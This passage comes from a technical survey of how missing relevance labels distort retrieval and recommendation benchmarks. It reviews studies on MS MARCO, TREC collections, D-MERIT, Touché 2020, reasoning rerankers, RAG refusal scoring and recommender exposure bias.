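The fourth column, which Ban and colleagues call Hole@10, differs from the usual hole rate because it counts only unlabelled passages that turned out to be relevant. It is therefore the amount by which missing labels had lowered precision@10.

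Hit@10 rose on every dataset, by .17 on average, but nDCG@10 fell by .03 on average and rose clearly only on MS MARCO. Ban and colleagues suggest that nDCG@10 may not suit benchmarks with many labels. But if the new labels are right, a simpler explanation is that the old nDCG scores were too high, as in the earlier example where a single label at rank 1 gave a perfect score. TREC-COVID did not have this problem because its queries had hundreds of labelled papers from the start, enough to fill the ideal top ten.

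The new labels also changed the rank of 20 of the 25 retrieval systems. Arctic, a recent dense retriever, had the highest Hit@10, which rose from .76 to .87. BM25's score rose from .42 to .65. Three methods in which a language model rewrites the query before BM25 searches with it gained the most, between .24 and .27.

Ban and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the old benchmarks underestimated advanced retrievers most. Newly found relevant passages made up 20.8% of Arctic's top-ten results and 14.6% of BM25's, so precision@10 had understated Arctic more. But Hit@10 had understated BM25 more, because one labelled passage is enough for a hit and Arctic had usually found one already.

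### Why better retrieval seemed not to improve answers

When a language model writes answers from retrieved passages, a better retriever often improves the answers less than its scores would suggest. A common explanation is that the passages conflict with what the model learned in training. Ban and colleagues argue that wrong retrieval scores are another cause. If a retriever finds an unlabelled passage and the model answers correctly from it, the benchmark records a failed retrieval and a correct answer, which makes it look as if the model already knew the answer.

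To test this, the team measured agreement between retrieval and generation, meaning the share of queries on which both succeeded or both failed. Retrieval counted as successful if the top ten contained a labelled passage, and GPT-4o judged the answers. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writing the answers, agreement rose from .70 under the old labels to .84 under the new ones. The increase was largest on MS MARCO, from .59 to .88. With two other language models, average agreement rose from .66 to .76 and from .69 to .78.

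Some of this improvement comes from the method itself. DREAM accepted a passage if it supported a listed answer, and GPT-4o compared the generated answers with the same list, so a valid answer missing from the list could count as a failure for both retrieval and generation. With agreement of .76 to .84, retrieval and generation still disagree on between a sixth and a quarter of queries, and conflicts with the model's own knowledge may explain some of those.

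### Copies of a document and copies of a fact

Some unlabelled passages are relevant because they are identical to a labelled one. BRIGHT is a benchmark whose queries require reasoning, such as finding a theorem that helps to solve a given problem. *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (Sharifymoghaddam, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that up to 38% of the documents in a task were exact duplicates. In some cases, the labels marked only one copy as relevant, so a retriever that returned another copy got no credit.

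The team marked every copy of a relevant document as relevant and rescored four retrievers on the seven tasks built from StackExchange questions. Average nDCG@10 rose by only 0.1 to 0.4 points out of 100, or 0.2 to 0.5 points after a language model reranked the results. The other five tasks had no unlabelled copies of relevant documents.

Most of the duplicates were poor-quality fragments unrelated to any query. About 35% of the documents in the robotics task repeat another document, but the new labels changed almost none of the scores there. On the Stack Overflow task, where 38% are repeats, the best retriever's score rose from 36.2 to 37.6. Stronger retrievers generally gained more, since they were more likely to have found the relevant copies.

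Exact copies are only a small part of the problem, because different documents can contain the same information. Kochergin and Konovalov examined cases where a strong retriever found an answer but no gold document, and sorted them by the document that contained the answer.

| Document containing the answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Collected as a negative example for the same question | 41% |
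| Gold document for another turn of the conversation | 19% |
| Near-copy of a gold document | 14% |
| Another part of the gold page | 13% |

The largest group consists of documents chosen as negatives because they resembled an answer. A language model identified these cases, so some may be mistakes. The team checked this on MTRAG, a dataset that records which passages human annotators read and rejected. Only one of the 109 such cases there rested entirely on rejected passages, so the model was mostly crediting passages that nobody had judged.

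Long documents also repeat facts within a single file. Yuan and colleagues found that crediting these copies raised recall@1 by 13 to 24 points on the affected questions but changed the overall scores little, so the effect on a benchmark depends on how often copies occur. In their main test sample, 19.5% of questions had a copy of a required fact outside the gold evidence. The figure was 43% in an earlier sample, which they used to develop their rules, and they can't fully explain the difference.

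The frequency also depends heavily on document type. Copies affected 14 of 26 questions about financial reports (54%), where the same figure may appear in several statements, and 4% of questions about tutorial slides. About half of the affected questions in the test sample had a copy in a different form, typically a sentence that repeats a value from a chart. These shares are probably too low, because the annotating model missed some copies. Two reviewers found copies for two of 15 questions that the model had marked as having none. Correcting for such misses would raise the 19.5% to between 30% and 33%, though this estimate is rough because it rests on only 15 questions.

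### A smaller gap in MIRACL

MIRACL is a set of search questions in 18 languages, with each language's Wikipedia as the corpus (Zhang, Thakur and colleagues, 2022, *Making a MIRACL*). Its 31 annotators, all native speakers, read the opening of a Wikipedia article and wrote questions that the opening did not answer but that were likely to have precise, unambiguous answers. They then judged the top ten passages from a combination of BM25 and two neural retrievers. Unlike the MS MARCO editors, they labelled irrelevant passages as well as relevant ones.

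*Extending English IR Methods to Multi-lingual IR* (Lassance, 2023) describes the winning entry in a competition based on MIRACL, which combined many retrievers stronger than those used to select passages for labelling. Lassance therefore suspected that the entry was finding relevant passages no annotator had seen, and checked the first result for each of the 343 French development questions. Annotators had marked 217 of these results relevant and 93 irrelevant, leaving 33 unjudged.

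The original baseline had also ranked 28 of the 33 in its top 200, and Lassance found that 15 of these were relevant. Counting these 15 as relevant raises the share of questions with a relevant first result from 63% to 68%. Even if all 33 had been relevant, the share would have been 73%. Lassance concludes that incomplete labels are a smaller problem than expected.

Another four of the 28 would have been relevant if the corpus had kept the full text. For a question about when the first Academy Awards ceremony took place, the system found a passage that describes the ceremony but lacks its date, probably because the software that extracted the text from Wikipedia deleted linked dates.

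The main difference from MS MARCO is how many results have no label. Lassance found 54% of the checked passages relevant, not far below the 70% that Qu and colleagues reported. But fewer than 10% of the first results were unjudged, while at least 63% of the first results from Qu and colleagues' retriever had no positive label.

The check covers one language and only the first result. Labels are much sparser further down the ranking. Lassance reports that, across languages, annotators had judged only 48.5% of the best run's top ten results. Precision@10 could therefore be much too low on MIRACL, unless most of the unjudged passages are irrelevant. That is plausible for questions with one precise answer, but Lassance did not test it. The gap may also be larger in English, where more than 100 of the 799 development questions had an unjudged first result.

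### Why the gap varies

Ban and colleagues attribute the large gap on MS MARCO to the size of its corpus, since a larger corpus can contain more unlabelled answers. The gap does tend to grow with corpus size in their results. But the French part of MIRACL has a small gap at the first rank, even though it has 14.6 million passages and MS MARCO has 8.8 million.

How often the corpus repeats the same information probably matters more. MS MARCO's passages come from web searches, and many cover the same subjects, so dozens of pages may give the same conversion from megahertz to kilohertz. Natural Questions uses Wikipedia, which covers most subjects in one main article. Ban and colleagues found 7 relevant passages per query there, compared with 17 on MS MARCO. Financial reports and tutorial slides differ in the same way on a smaller scale.

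Broad queries also have more relevant passages. Only a few passages state the date of the first Academy Awards, but a TREC-COVID query covers a whole research topic and has hundreds of relevant papers. An ambiguous question can match many passages because almost anything on the subject seems to answer it. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* therefore discarded training questions with more than seven detected false negatives, such as "what color is amber urine?" A broad query leaves many relevant passages unlabelled only if assessors have too little time for it. TREC's assessors judged hundreds of papers per query, so BM25's score hardly changed when Thakur and colleagues added missing judgements.

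The remaining factor is which systems supplied the candidates. MS MARCO's passages came from a single search engine, MIRACL's from three different methods, and TREC-COVID's from many teams, although their systems leaned towards keywords. More systems help only if they find different passages. Ban and colleagues tested this by adding their 25 systems to the BRIDGE pool one at a time, in ten random orders. The number of newly found passages fell quickly, and the last systems added almost none. They take this as evidence that the pool is nearly complete. But many of the 25 are models trained on MS MARCO, and all contributed only their top ten results, so a new type of retriever could still find relevant passages that are missing from BRIDGE.

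## Do missing labels change which system looks best?

Researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare systems, so they care more about the order of the scores than the scores themselves. The usual defence of incomplete labels is that they lower every system's score by about the same amount, so the better system still comes out ahead.

The argument that missing labels don't change which system looks best comes from research on TREC's pooled collections, where it holds up well. Many newer benchmarks don't meet the conditions that made it hold there.

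### The evidence from TREC

Zobel (1998), in *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?*, examined the TREC results of the time and found that the systems' relative performance looked reliable. However, the pools had probably missed many relevant documents, which made recall figures too high.

Buckley and Voorhees (2004), in *Retrieval Evaluation with Incomplete Information*, then tested how removing labels changes the ranking of systems. They used three TREC collections with 73 to 124 *runs* each. A run is one system's ranked lists for all the queries. They deleted labels at random, in steps, until only 1% remained, and at each step compared the ranking of the runs with the ranking under the full set of labels. They counted two rankings as equivalent if Kendall's tau was above .9 and as noticeably different if it was below .8. When there are no ties,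 the share of pairs in the wrong order is (1 − τ)/2, so these limits correspond to 5% and 10% of pairs.

The usual metrics gave quite different rankings once most of the labels were removed. Buckley and Voorhees proposed a new metric, *bpref*, which ignores unjudged documents and penalises a system for ranking documents judged irrelevant above those judged relevant. With bpref, tau stayed above .9 until half of the labels were removed from the noisiest collection, and until three quarters were removed from TREC-8, a collection from 1999.

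This result depends on the deletions being random. Buckley and Voorhees assumed that the full set of labels was fair to every system, and a random subset of fair labels is also fair. They left open whether bpref could fairly score a new system that had not contributed to the pool.

Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin (2022), in *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?*, tested this on TREC-8, which has 50 topics and about 525,000 documents. They added five new runs, two from keyword search and three from neural models, to the 129 original ones. They then pooled the top 50 results from the new runs and from 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pool. TREC assessors judged the 3,842 pooled documents that had no label and found only 158 relevant. The original labels included 4,728 relevant documents.

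The order of the 134 runs hardly changed. Tau was .9991 for precision@10 and .9933 for *mean average precision* (MAP), which averages the precision at the rank of each relevant document. For MAP, this means about 30 of the 8,911 pairs of runs swapped places.

TREC-8's labels took a lot of work. The original pool took the top 100 results from 71 runs, and assessors judged 86,830 documents. Some runs were "manual", meaning a person had adjusted the queries or searched interactively. These runs alone contributed 1,131 of the relevant documents, and the new pools recovered fewer than 100 of those. TREC also chose topics it expected to have fairly few relevant documents.

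The neural models were a limited test because Voorhees and colleagues had trained them on MS MARCO and did not adapt them to news articles. The dense retriever came 96th out of 134, behind plain BM25 in 76th place. A better neural model might find more unlabelled documents, but to change the comparison it would also have to rank them above most of the labelled ones on many topics, which Voorhees and colleagues consider unlikely. They limit their conclusion to TREC-8 and collections built in a similar way, and note that earlier warnings about neural systems concerned shallow pools.

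### One label per query, chosen in different ways

To test the defence of sparse labels, researchers need a benchmark with nearly complete labels, so that they can hide most of them and see whether the ranking changes. Rassin and colleagues built one, D-MERIT, from 6.5 million passages in the introductions of Wikipedia articles. Each query describes a group, such as "names of first World War camoufleurs", and a passage is relevant if it shows that someone or something belongs to the group.

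For each group, the team took the members from a Wikipedia list page and collected the articles that link to them. GPT-4 then judged about 250,000 candidate passages. The finished benchmark has 1,196 queries and 60,333 relevant passages, or about 50 per query. Some of these labels are wrong. Human raters checked 650 passages that GPT-4 had accepted and 650 it had rejected, and disagreed with 141 of the acceptances and 57 of the rejections.

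Rassin and colleagues ranked 12 retrievers by recall@20, first with all the labels and then with only one label per query, which they chose in several ways.

| How the single label was chosen | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| At random | .936 | 3.2% |
| From the article that most other articles link to | .696 | 15.1% |
| Shortest relevant passage | .696 | 15.1% |
| Longest relevant passage | .545 | 22.8% |
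| First relevant passage that an existing retriever found | .616 | 19.2% |

The first row is an average over 1,000 random draws. About two of the 66 pairs of retrievers were in the wrong order, although the benchmark had lost about 98% of its labels. The last row is an average over the 12 retrievers, each used in turn to choose the labels. The team left that retriever out of the comparison because it has an advantage. Of the remaining 55 pairs, ten or eleven were in the wrong order. Choosing labels this way is closest to common practice, in which annotators read down a search engine's results until they find an answer.

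So the way the label was chosen mattered much more than having only one. With one label per query, the recall@*k* that a system can expect is

$$\sum_{d \in \mathcal{R}} w_d \,\mathbf{1}[d \text{ in top } k]$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of relevant passages and *w_d* is the probability that passage *d* gets the label. A random choice gives every relevant passage the same weight, so the sum is the true recall. With 1,196 queries, the standard error of a system's average recall is at most about .014.

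Labels chosen by a retriever favor the kind of passage it finds easily. Suppose a query has ten relevant passages, and six of them share words with it. A keyword system finds five of those six and none of the other four, so its true recall is .50. A dense retriever finds three of the six and three of the four, so its true recall is .60. If a keyword search chooses the label, the labelled passage is always one of the six. The keyword system's expected score is then 5/6, or .83, and the dense retriever's is 3/6, or .50. More queries of the same kind would not correct this, because the error favors the keyword system every time.

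In D-MERIT, the rank of QLD, an older keyword method, depended on which system chose the labels. QLD came first among the remaining retrievers when BM25 chose them, and last when DPR or any of three other systems that use neural models did.

Choosing labels at random is not practical, because an annotator would have to read random passages until one was relevant. Rassin and colleagues estimate that this would take about 16,000 passages per query on MS MARCO. The real number is probably much higher, because they mistook the 11,386 judgements in the TREC 2020 collection for relevant passages. The collection has about 31 passages labelled relevant per query. Even if the pool missed another 31, an annotator would need to read roughly 140,000 passages to find one relevant passage.

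Pooling requires judging far fewer passages, but it missed many relevant ones on D-MERIT. For 23 random queries, the team pooled the top 20 results from all 12 retrievers and got 2,329 passages. Only 346 of these were relevant, while the team's own method had found 990 for the same queries. The pool added just 35 that the method had missed. Even if a fifth of GPT-4's labels are wrong, the pool probably contained fewer than half of the relevant passages. The team estimates that a pool of the top 100 results would have contained 638. D-MERIT is a hard case for pooling because its queries have dozens of answers and it was built using links that most corpora don't have.

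The risk of ranking two systems in the wrong order also depends on how different they are. Rassin and colleagues sorted pairs of retrievers by how statistically significant their difference was under the full labels, then measured how often retriever-chosen labels put each pair in the wrong order.

| Significance of the true difference | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|
| *p* below .01 | 17.1% |
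| *p* from .01 to .05 | 33.3% |
| *p* of .05 or more | 50.0% |

The last row matters least, because even the full labels can't reliably separate those systems. Rassin and colleagues conclude that a single label is likely to rank two systems correctly if one is far better, though one in six such pairs was still in the wrong order. Labelling about 20% of the relevant passages brought the error rate for these pairs down to around 10%. For pairs with no significant difference, reaching the same error rate took nearly all the labels.

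These results come from one dataset, where each query is a request for all members of a group. Most MS MARCO queries need only one answer, and Rassin and colleagues could not directly test whether their findings apply to them.

### Beating a perfect score on MS MARCO

Arabzadeh and colleagues tested MS MARCO itself, without trying to find every relevant passage. Since MRR@10 counts the labelled passage as the right answer, they asked people whether it was actually better than another passage.

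The researchers used a ranking system that combines keyword search with two neural rerankers. It was well over a year old and ranked 30th on the MS MARCO leaderboard. Its top result was the labelled passage for 1,868 of the 6,980 development queries and a different passage for the other 5,112. For each query where the two differed, a crowdworker saw both passages side by side, in random order, and picked the one that better answered the question. Every batch of ten pairs also contained three test pairs with an obviously irrelevant passage, and the researchers threw out the work of anyone who got one wrong.

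The workers preferred the system's passage in 2,996 cases (58.6%) and the labelled passage in 2,116. One query was for the steps of a waltz. The labelled passage gives only the leader's steps and refers to a diagram that the reader can't see. The system's top passage explains the basic box step in full. Both passages are relevant, so an assessor who judged them one at a time might have given them the same label.

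When the system's top result was the labelled passage, workers compared it with the system's second result and preferred the labelled one only 65.7% of the time. Arabzadeh and colleagues estimate from this that workers chose wrongly about a third of the time. Random errors pull any result towards 50%, so the system's passage was probably better in more than 58.6% of cases. If workers picked the better passage 65.7% of the time throughout, the true share would be about 77%. That is an upper estimate, because some of the second results may have been better than the labelled passage, which would mean workers made fewer errors.

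To study the leaderboard, the team then collected 16 runs and picked 500 queries at random from those where the better runs did not all rank the labelled passage first. For each query, they pooled the labelled passage with the top result from 11 of the runs, and workers compared every pair of passages in the pool. The passage that won the most comparisons became the new *preference label*. For 46 queries, three passages tied because each beat one of the other two and lost to the other, so all three got the label.

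Arabzadeh and colleagues also scored an imaginary system that always ranks the original labelled passage first. It would earn a perfect 1.0 on the official leaderboard, but its MRR@10 under the preference labels was only .332. Twelve of the 16 real runs scored higher, and the best reached .583.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the imaginary system. Its score corresponds to exactly 166 of the 500 queries, so it apparently scored zero whenever another passage won, while real runs get partial credit for ranking the winning passage second or third. Comparing the top results directly avoids this problem, and three runs still beat the labelled passages by a statistically significant margin.

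The order of the runs also changed, with a tau of .65 between the rankings under the original and preference labels. In the scores that Arabzadeh and colleagues publish, 21 of the 120 pairs of runs swap places, and 19 of those swaps are among the top ten runs. Tau for the top ten is about .16, not much better than a random order. The run that led under the original labels fell to seventh, and the third-placed run moved up to first. The weak runs rank low under both sets of labels, but which strong run looks best depends on the set used.

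Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. The top ten runs were within .06 of each other under the original labels, 500 queries are too few to separate such close scores reliably, and the workers made many mistakes. Only the original labelled passage, or a passage that one of the 11 pooled runs had ranked first, could win a preference label. One run improved noticeably compared with runs that had similar official scores. To check whether the passages it had contributed explained this, the team recalculated the labels without them, and the improvement remained. The experiment gives good reason to doubt the official order of the top runs but does not establish that the new order is correct.

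### Rerankers that reason

The TREC 2019 Deep Learning collection has over 200 judgements per query on the same MS MARCO passages. According to *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020), the collection's organisers pooled the top ten results of both neural and traditional systems, which was unusual at the time. The collection should therefore be fairer to neural systems than older ones.

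The scoring was still unfair to Rank1, the reranker from Weller and colleagues that writes out its reasoning. Its top ten results included unlabelled passages. The team judged most of these relevant, and they had a large effect on the ranking of systems.

| Reranker | Top-ten passages already judged | nDCG@10, original labels | nDCG@10, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankLLaMA, 13 billion parameters | 96.1% | 77.2 | 76.9 |
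| RankLLaMA, 7 billion | 96.1% | 76.2 | 76.9 |
| MonoT5, 3 billion | 91.2% | 72.0 | 74.8 |
| Rank1, 7 billion | 83.5% | 66.1 | 78.6 |
| Rank1, 32 billion | 81.9% | 66.0 | 80.1 |
| Rank1, 14 billion | 82.3% | 64.8 | 77.6 |

Every version of Rank1 was 6 to 12 points behind every older reranker with the original labels, but ahead of all of them with the corrected labels. Ten of the 15 pairs of systems changed order, which gives a tau of −.40, so the corrected ranking is closer to the reverse of the original than to the original.

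Weller and colleagues reread 295 passages, all either unjudged or counted as wrong. They did not recheck passages that NIST's assessors had marked relevant, so almost every change could only add relevant passages. They also overruled the assessors on about 6% of each reranker's top-ten passages, but that helped all the rerankers about equally. The reversal came from the unjudged passages, which were far more common in Rank1's results.

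Rank1's final lead of one to five points over the older rerankers is weak evidence that it is better. The judges had built Rank1 and the collection has only 43 queries, so lenient judging or chance could easily account for the lead. Neither is as likely to explain why a deficit of 6 to 12 points disappeared, so most of the original deficit was probably an effect of the labels.

Rank1 also trailed the older rerankers on nine BEIR datasets, with an average nDCG@10 of 41 to 42 against 44 to 45. Weller and colleagues report many similar label problems in those datasets but did not re-judge them. On one of them, Touché 2020, Rank1 scored 20 to 27 and BM25 scored 35. A separate study re-judged Touché 2020 for other neural systems, and its results show that we can't assume missing labels explain every loss.

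### New labels that did not change the winner

Touché 2020 asks systems to find arguments about debated questions, such as whether to ban bottled water. It has 49 queries and 382,545 arguments from debating websites. The organisers pooled only the top five results from 12 submitted rankings, and most of the participants' systems relied on keyword search. BM25 beat every neural retriever on this benchmark, which gave reason to suspect missing labels.

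In 2024, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues examined six retrievers in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*. Between 60% and 78% of the retrievers' top-ten results were unjudged. The team cleaned the corpus by deleting the titles and arguments of fewer than 20 words. Annotators with debating experience then judged every remaining unjudged result in the top tens, 1,064 in total, and found about 78% of them relevant.

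| Retriever | Hole@10, original | nDCG@10, original | nDCG@10, cleaned corpus | nDCG@10, cleaned corpus and new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 61.6% | .367 | .467 | .785 |
| CITADEL+ | 60.2% | .339 | .362 | .703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 66.3% | .272 | .326 | .679 |
| DRAGON+ | 69.2% | .249 | .340 | .718 |
| Contriever | 71.4% | .205 | .303 | .650 |
| TAS-B | 77.8% | .162 | .306 | .682 |

The original scores were far too low for every retriever, and TAS-B's rose by .52. But BM25 still won, by at least .067.

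The last two columns separate the effect of the new labels from that of the cleaning. The new labels added .318 to BM25's score and between .341 and .378 to the neural retrievers' scores. The missing labels had therefore lowered every system's score by a large and nearly equal amount, which is close to what the classic defence predicts. But on TREC-COVID, new judgements added much more to dense retrievers' scores than to BM25's, enough to put ANCE ahead.

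Thakur and colleagues attribute the neural retrievers' losses mainly to document length. In the original corpus, 52% of TAS-B's top-ten results were texts of fewer than 20 words with no relevant label, compared with 0.8% of BM25's. For a query about privatising social security, DRAGON+'s top result was a text with a matching title and only the word "Pass" as its body, evidently from a debater who had skipped a turn.

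The cleaning removed such texts, but the neural retrievers still handled length poorly. The team tested this by repeating a document's text several times, which should not lower its score. BM25 satisfied this rule in more than 99% of cases, and the neural retrievers did so in 35% to 79%.

The judgements were fairly subjective. Agreement between annotators was .31 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With 49 queries, the smallest gap, between BM25 and DRAGON+, could also be partly due to chance. But every neural retriever scored below BM25 after annotators had judged all of its top results, so unjudged results can't explain the lower scores.

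### Scoring refusals

Missing labels can also distort comparisons of language models that answer from retrieved documents. A good model refuses when the documents don't contain the answer. Kochergin and Konovalov tested a rule that counts a refusal as correct whenever the set has no gold document.

This rule gets less reliable as retrieval improves. The next table gives the figures for all four retrievers, using only the sets without a gold document. In the last two columns, Kochergin and Konovalov also leave out sets that contain part of the answer.

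| Retriever's nDCG@10 | Sets that contain the answer | "Insufficient" verdicts that were right, main LLM judge | "Insufficient" verdicts that were right, blind audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| .18 | 28% | 68% | 70% |
| .44 | 45% | 44% | 62% |
| .55 | 68% | 18% | 23% |
| .59 | 72% | 10% | 21% |

Suppose a language model always recognises whether the answer is present. Given 100 sets from the strongest retriever that contain no gold document, it answers 72 questions and refuses 28. The rule counts all 72 answers as mistakes, so the model scores 28%. With the weakest retriever, the same model would score 72%. A model that always refuses would score 100% with both.

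Kochergin and Konovalov found distortions of this kind with three small Qwen3 models, each of which rated its confidence that the documents contained the answer. They scored these ratings by AUROC, the probability that a model is more confident about a randomly chosen sufficient set than about a randomly chosen insufficient one, where .5 is chance. With the strongest retriever, all three models scored between .50 and .54 when the rule decided which sets were sufficient. When an LLM judge read the sets and decided instead, the 4-billion-parameter model scored .72 and the 8-billion-parameter model .68.

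The rule also ranked the wrong method first for detecting insufficient documents. That method was the retriever's own score for its results, which doesn't involve reading the documents. With the second-weakest retriever, this score (adjusted for differences between subject areas) beat the 4-billion-parameter model by .11 under the rule but lost to it by .17 under the labels based on content. The score did well under the rule because the rule records whether the retriever found a gold document, and the retriever's score predicts that well.

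Replacing the rule with the judge's labels changed the sign or statistical significance of 75 of the 258 comparisons that a typical study might report, including 13 that changed sign. Replacing the first LLM judge with another changed only 25, and none changed sign, so the choice of rule matters more than the choice of judge.

These results depend on the LLM labels being right. Kochergin and Konovalov ran several checks on the labels besides the blind audit and the search for copies of gold documents.

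- They gave the judges documents retrieved for a different conversation in the same subject area, which should almost never contain the answer. One main judge accepted none of these 858 sets and the other accepted 4.1%. Correcting for the second judge's leniency lowered the 72% in the table to 70%.
- They repeated the labelling with four small models from four developers. All four showed the same decline, but they wrongly accepted 7% to 31% of the unrelated sets, so they are too lenient to give reliable percentages.
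- They had the 4-billion-parameter model answer the questions from sets without a gold document. It answered 62% to 67% correctly when the judge had found the answer in the set and 23% to 30% when the judge had not. Without any documents, it answered 1% correctly, because it refused almost every time, as instructed.
- On MTRAG, the main judge accepted 59% of the gold passages and only 8% of those that human annotators had rejected.

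The third check is the most informative because it tests whether a model can use the documents, rather than whether a judge thinks they look relevant. The team ran it on three of the four retrievers, leaving out the strongest. Another model marked the answers, and a second marker gave almost the same results.

The effect also appeared on MTRAG, which has human gold labels and no collected difficult negatives that might contain the answer. Among retrieved sets with no gold passage, 23% contained the answer for the weakest retriever, compared with about 40% for the two strongest.

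The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because the judges and the auditor all saw the reference answer and could share a tendency to accept documents on the right topic. Kochergin and Konovalov therefore rely on the trend. They recommend that benchmarks score refusals by whether each retrieved set contains the answer, and that researchers who still use the rule check a sample by hand for every retriever they compare.

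## Do recommendation datasets show the same gap?

Recommendation datasets have the same gap, and it is harder to fill because relevance depends on the user. An outside judge can check whether a passage gives the date of the first Academy Awards, but not whether a particular viewer found a film worth watching.

The usual test of a recommender hides some of each user's past choices (often 20%) and scores the system on whether it recommends them. Every other recommendation counts as a miss, including items the user would have loved but never came across. Smucker and Chamani (2025), in *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives*, note that this rewards a system for recommending films the user already knows, although a recommender is presumably meant to find unfamiliar ones.

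The labels are also sparse. MovieLens-32M, a standard dataset, has 32 million ratings that about 200,000 people entered on a film website over more than two decades. These ratings cover less than 0.2% of the possible user-film pairs.

### Why the missing ratings are not random

Real ratings depend on what people came across, what they chose and how they felt about it, so the missing ratings are not random. Random gaps would do limited damage, as the results with randomly chosen labels on D-MERIT showed.

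*Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) studied which songs people choose to rate, using listeners of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio, who could rate each song as it played. Of the 5,400 listeners in the main analysis, 94% said they very often rate songs they love, but only 37% said the same of songs they feel neutral about. Each listener then rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among these ratings than among those the same people had entered by choice.

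Part of the difference comes from listeners steering their station towards music they liked. A change of mood during the survey doesn't explain the difference, because the two ratings agreed well in the roughly 1,700 cases where someone had rated the same song both ways.

*Exposure bias* is the distortion that arises because a dataset records users' opinions only on items they came across. *KuaiRec* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides it by cause into *popularity bias*, which occurs when systems show popular items more often, and *positivity bias*, which occurs when users pick items they expect to like. In a test with hidden ratings, popularity bias makes popular items more likely to have labels, so a system can gain points just by recommending them.

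Suppose a film that a user would enjoy has a .50 chance of a hidden rating if it is well known and a .05 chance if it is obscure. One system lists the most popular films, and another tailors its list to the user.

| System | Top five films | True precision@5 | Expected measured precision@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity list | Two well-known films the user would enjoy, three the user would not | .40 | (2 × .50)/5 = .20 |
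| Personalised | Four obscure films the user would enjoy, one the user would not | .80 | (4 × .05)/5 = .04 |

The popularity list is half as good and scores five times as high. Its label coverage is .50, against .05 for the personalised system.

### Simulating a perfect recommender

Tian and Ekstrand (2020), in *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, used simulated data to see how often a test picks the wrong system. They generated a complete record of the items each simulated user likes, then drew from it the smaller set that the user consumes, either at random or with popular items more likely to be chosen. They hid 20% of the consumed items and scored 50-item recommendation lists twice, once against the hidden items and once against the complete record.

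The recommenders included an "oracle", which knew the complete record and listed only items the user likes, and one that listed the most popular items. Tian and Ekstrand generated the users' tastes in two ways, one where users like each item independently of the others and one where some tastes go together. They tuned the simulations to resemble three real datasets: film ratings from MovieLens, ratings of digital albums on Amazon, and purchases on the games platform Steam. They ran each of the 12 resulting combinations 100 times.

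The hidden items made precision and mean reciprocal rank too low, often by a lot, and more so for the oracle than for the popularity list. Recall was correct on average when users consumed liked items at random, but too high when they favoured popular ones. The error in nDCG varied with the settings, so it would be hard to correct.

The oracle should always beat the popularity list. The table shows how often it did in the three combinations with the worst results.

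| Simulated dataset | Tastes | Items consumed | Precision@50 | Recall | MRR | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Independent | At random | 87% | 58% | 47% | 65% |
| MovieLens | Independent | Popular favoured | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Steam | Independent | Popular favoured | 100% | 5% | 0% | 85% |

In the other nine combinations, the oracle won at least 86% of runs on every metric, and usually 100%. The row of zeros is weak evidence because its simulation resembled the real MovieLens data less than the other three did.

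The Steam result is more worrying. Tian and Ekstrand consider it their most realistic case because the Steam data include inactive users, whom the other two datasets leave out, and because this simulation matched the Steam data best. But the match was loose, and the result depended on users' tastes being independent. Unlike real users, the simulated users also never consumed anything they disliked.

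### Datasets with fewer gaps

Gao and colleagues removed almost all of the gap for a small group of users in KuaiRec, a dataset from the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. They picked 1,411 users and 3,327 videos that many of those users had already watched. Over 15 days, they inserted the videos each user had not yet watched into that user's feed. KuaiRec covers 99.6% of the possible user-video pairs, and the rest are missing because some users had blocked certain creators. A video counts as liked if the user watched it for more than twice its length. The team admits that choosing widely watched videos favours popular ones.

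Gao and colleagues used the data to test eight conversational recommenders, which suggest videos and, in some cases, ask about the user's interests. A simulated user replied from the recorded preferences. The team kept 10% to 90% of the observations, in steps of ten points, choosing them at random, by popularity or by how many people liked the video. Each way of choosing gave nine reduced datasets, and so 72 ranks for the eight systems. The next table adds up the team's counts of ranks that differed from those on the full data. In the columns marked "gaps filled", a model had first estimated the missing preferences.

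| Observations kept | Ranks changed, success rate | Same, gaps filled | Ranks changed, number of turns | Same, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 28 of 72 | 26 of 72 | 44 of 72 | 60 of 72 |
| Mostly popular videos | 41 of 72 | 38 of 72 | 62 of 72 | 63 of 72 |
| Mostly well-liked videos | 34 of 72 | 34 of 72 | 58 of 72 | 59 of 72 |

Biased removal changed the rankings more than random removal did, and estimating the missing preferences barely helped. The counts overstate the effect somewhat, because a system that moves several places also changes the ranks of the systems it passes. Removing observations also makes the simulated user reject more videos, since it rejects every video without a recorded preference.

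The effect of removing observations also depends on the task. When each conversation had a single target video instead of many acceptable ones, removing observations at random did not change the order of the eight systems. When observations were removed based on popularity, only the recommender that always suggests the most popular videos changed rank. It did well when few observations remained and worse as the team restored observations of less popular videos.

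A cheaper approach is to collect a few ratings of randomly chosen items. Yahoo! R3 combines the random song ratings from Marlin and colleagues' study with more than 300,000 ratings that 15,400 listeners entered by choice. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a similar dataset called Coat. For this dataset, 290 crowdworkers shopped for a coat in a simulated online store that stocked 300, and each then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 picked at random. Researchers train a system on the self-chosen ratings and score it only on the random ones, so an item without a rating doesn't count as a miss.

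The scores are noisy because there are few random ratings. In Yahoo! R3, they cover 1% of user-song pairs. If a listener loves 20 of the 1,000 songs, there is about an 80% chance that none of them is among the ten songs the listener was randomly given to rate.

### Weighting ratings by their chance of being observed

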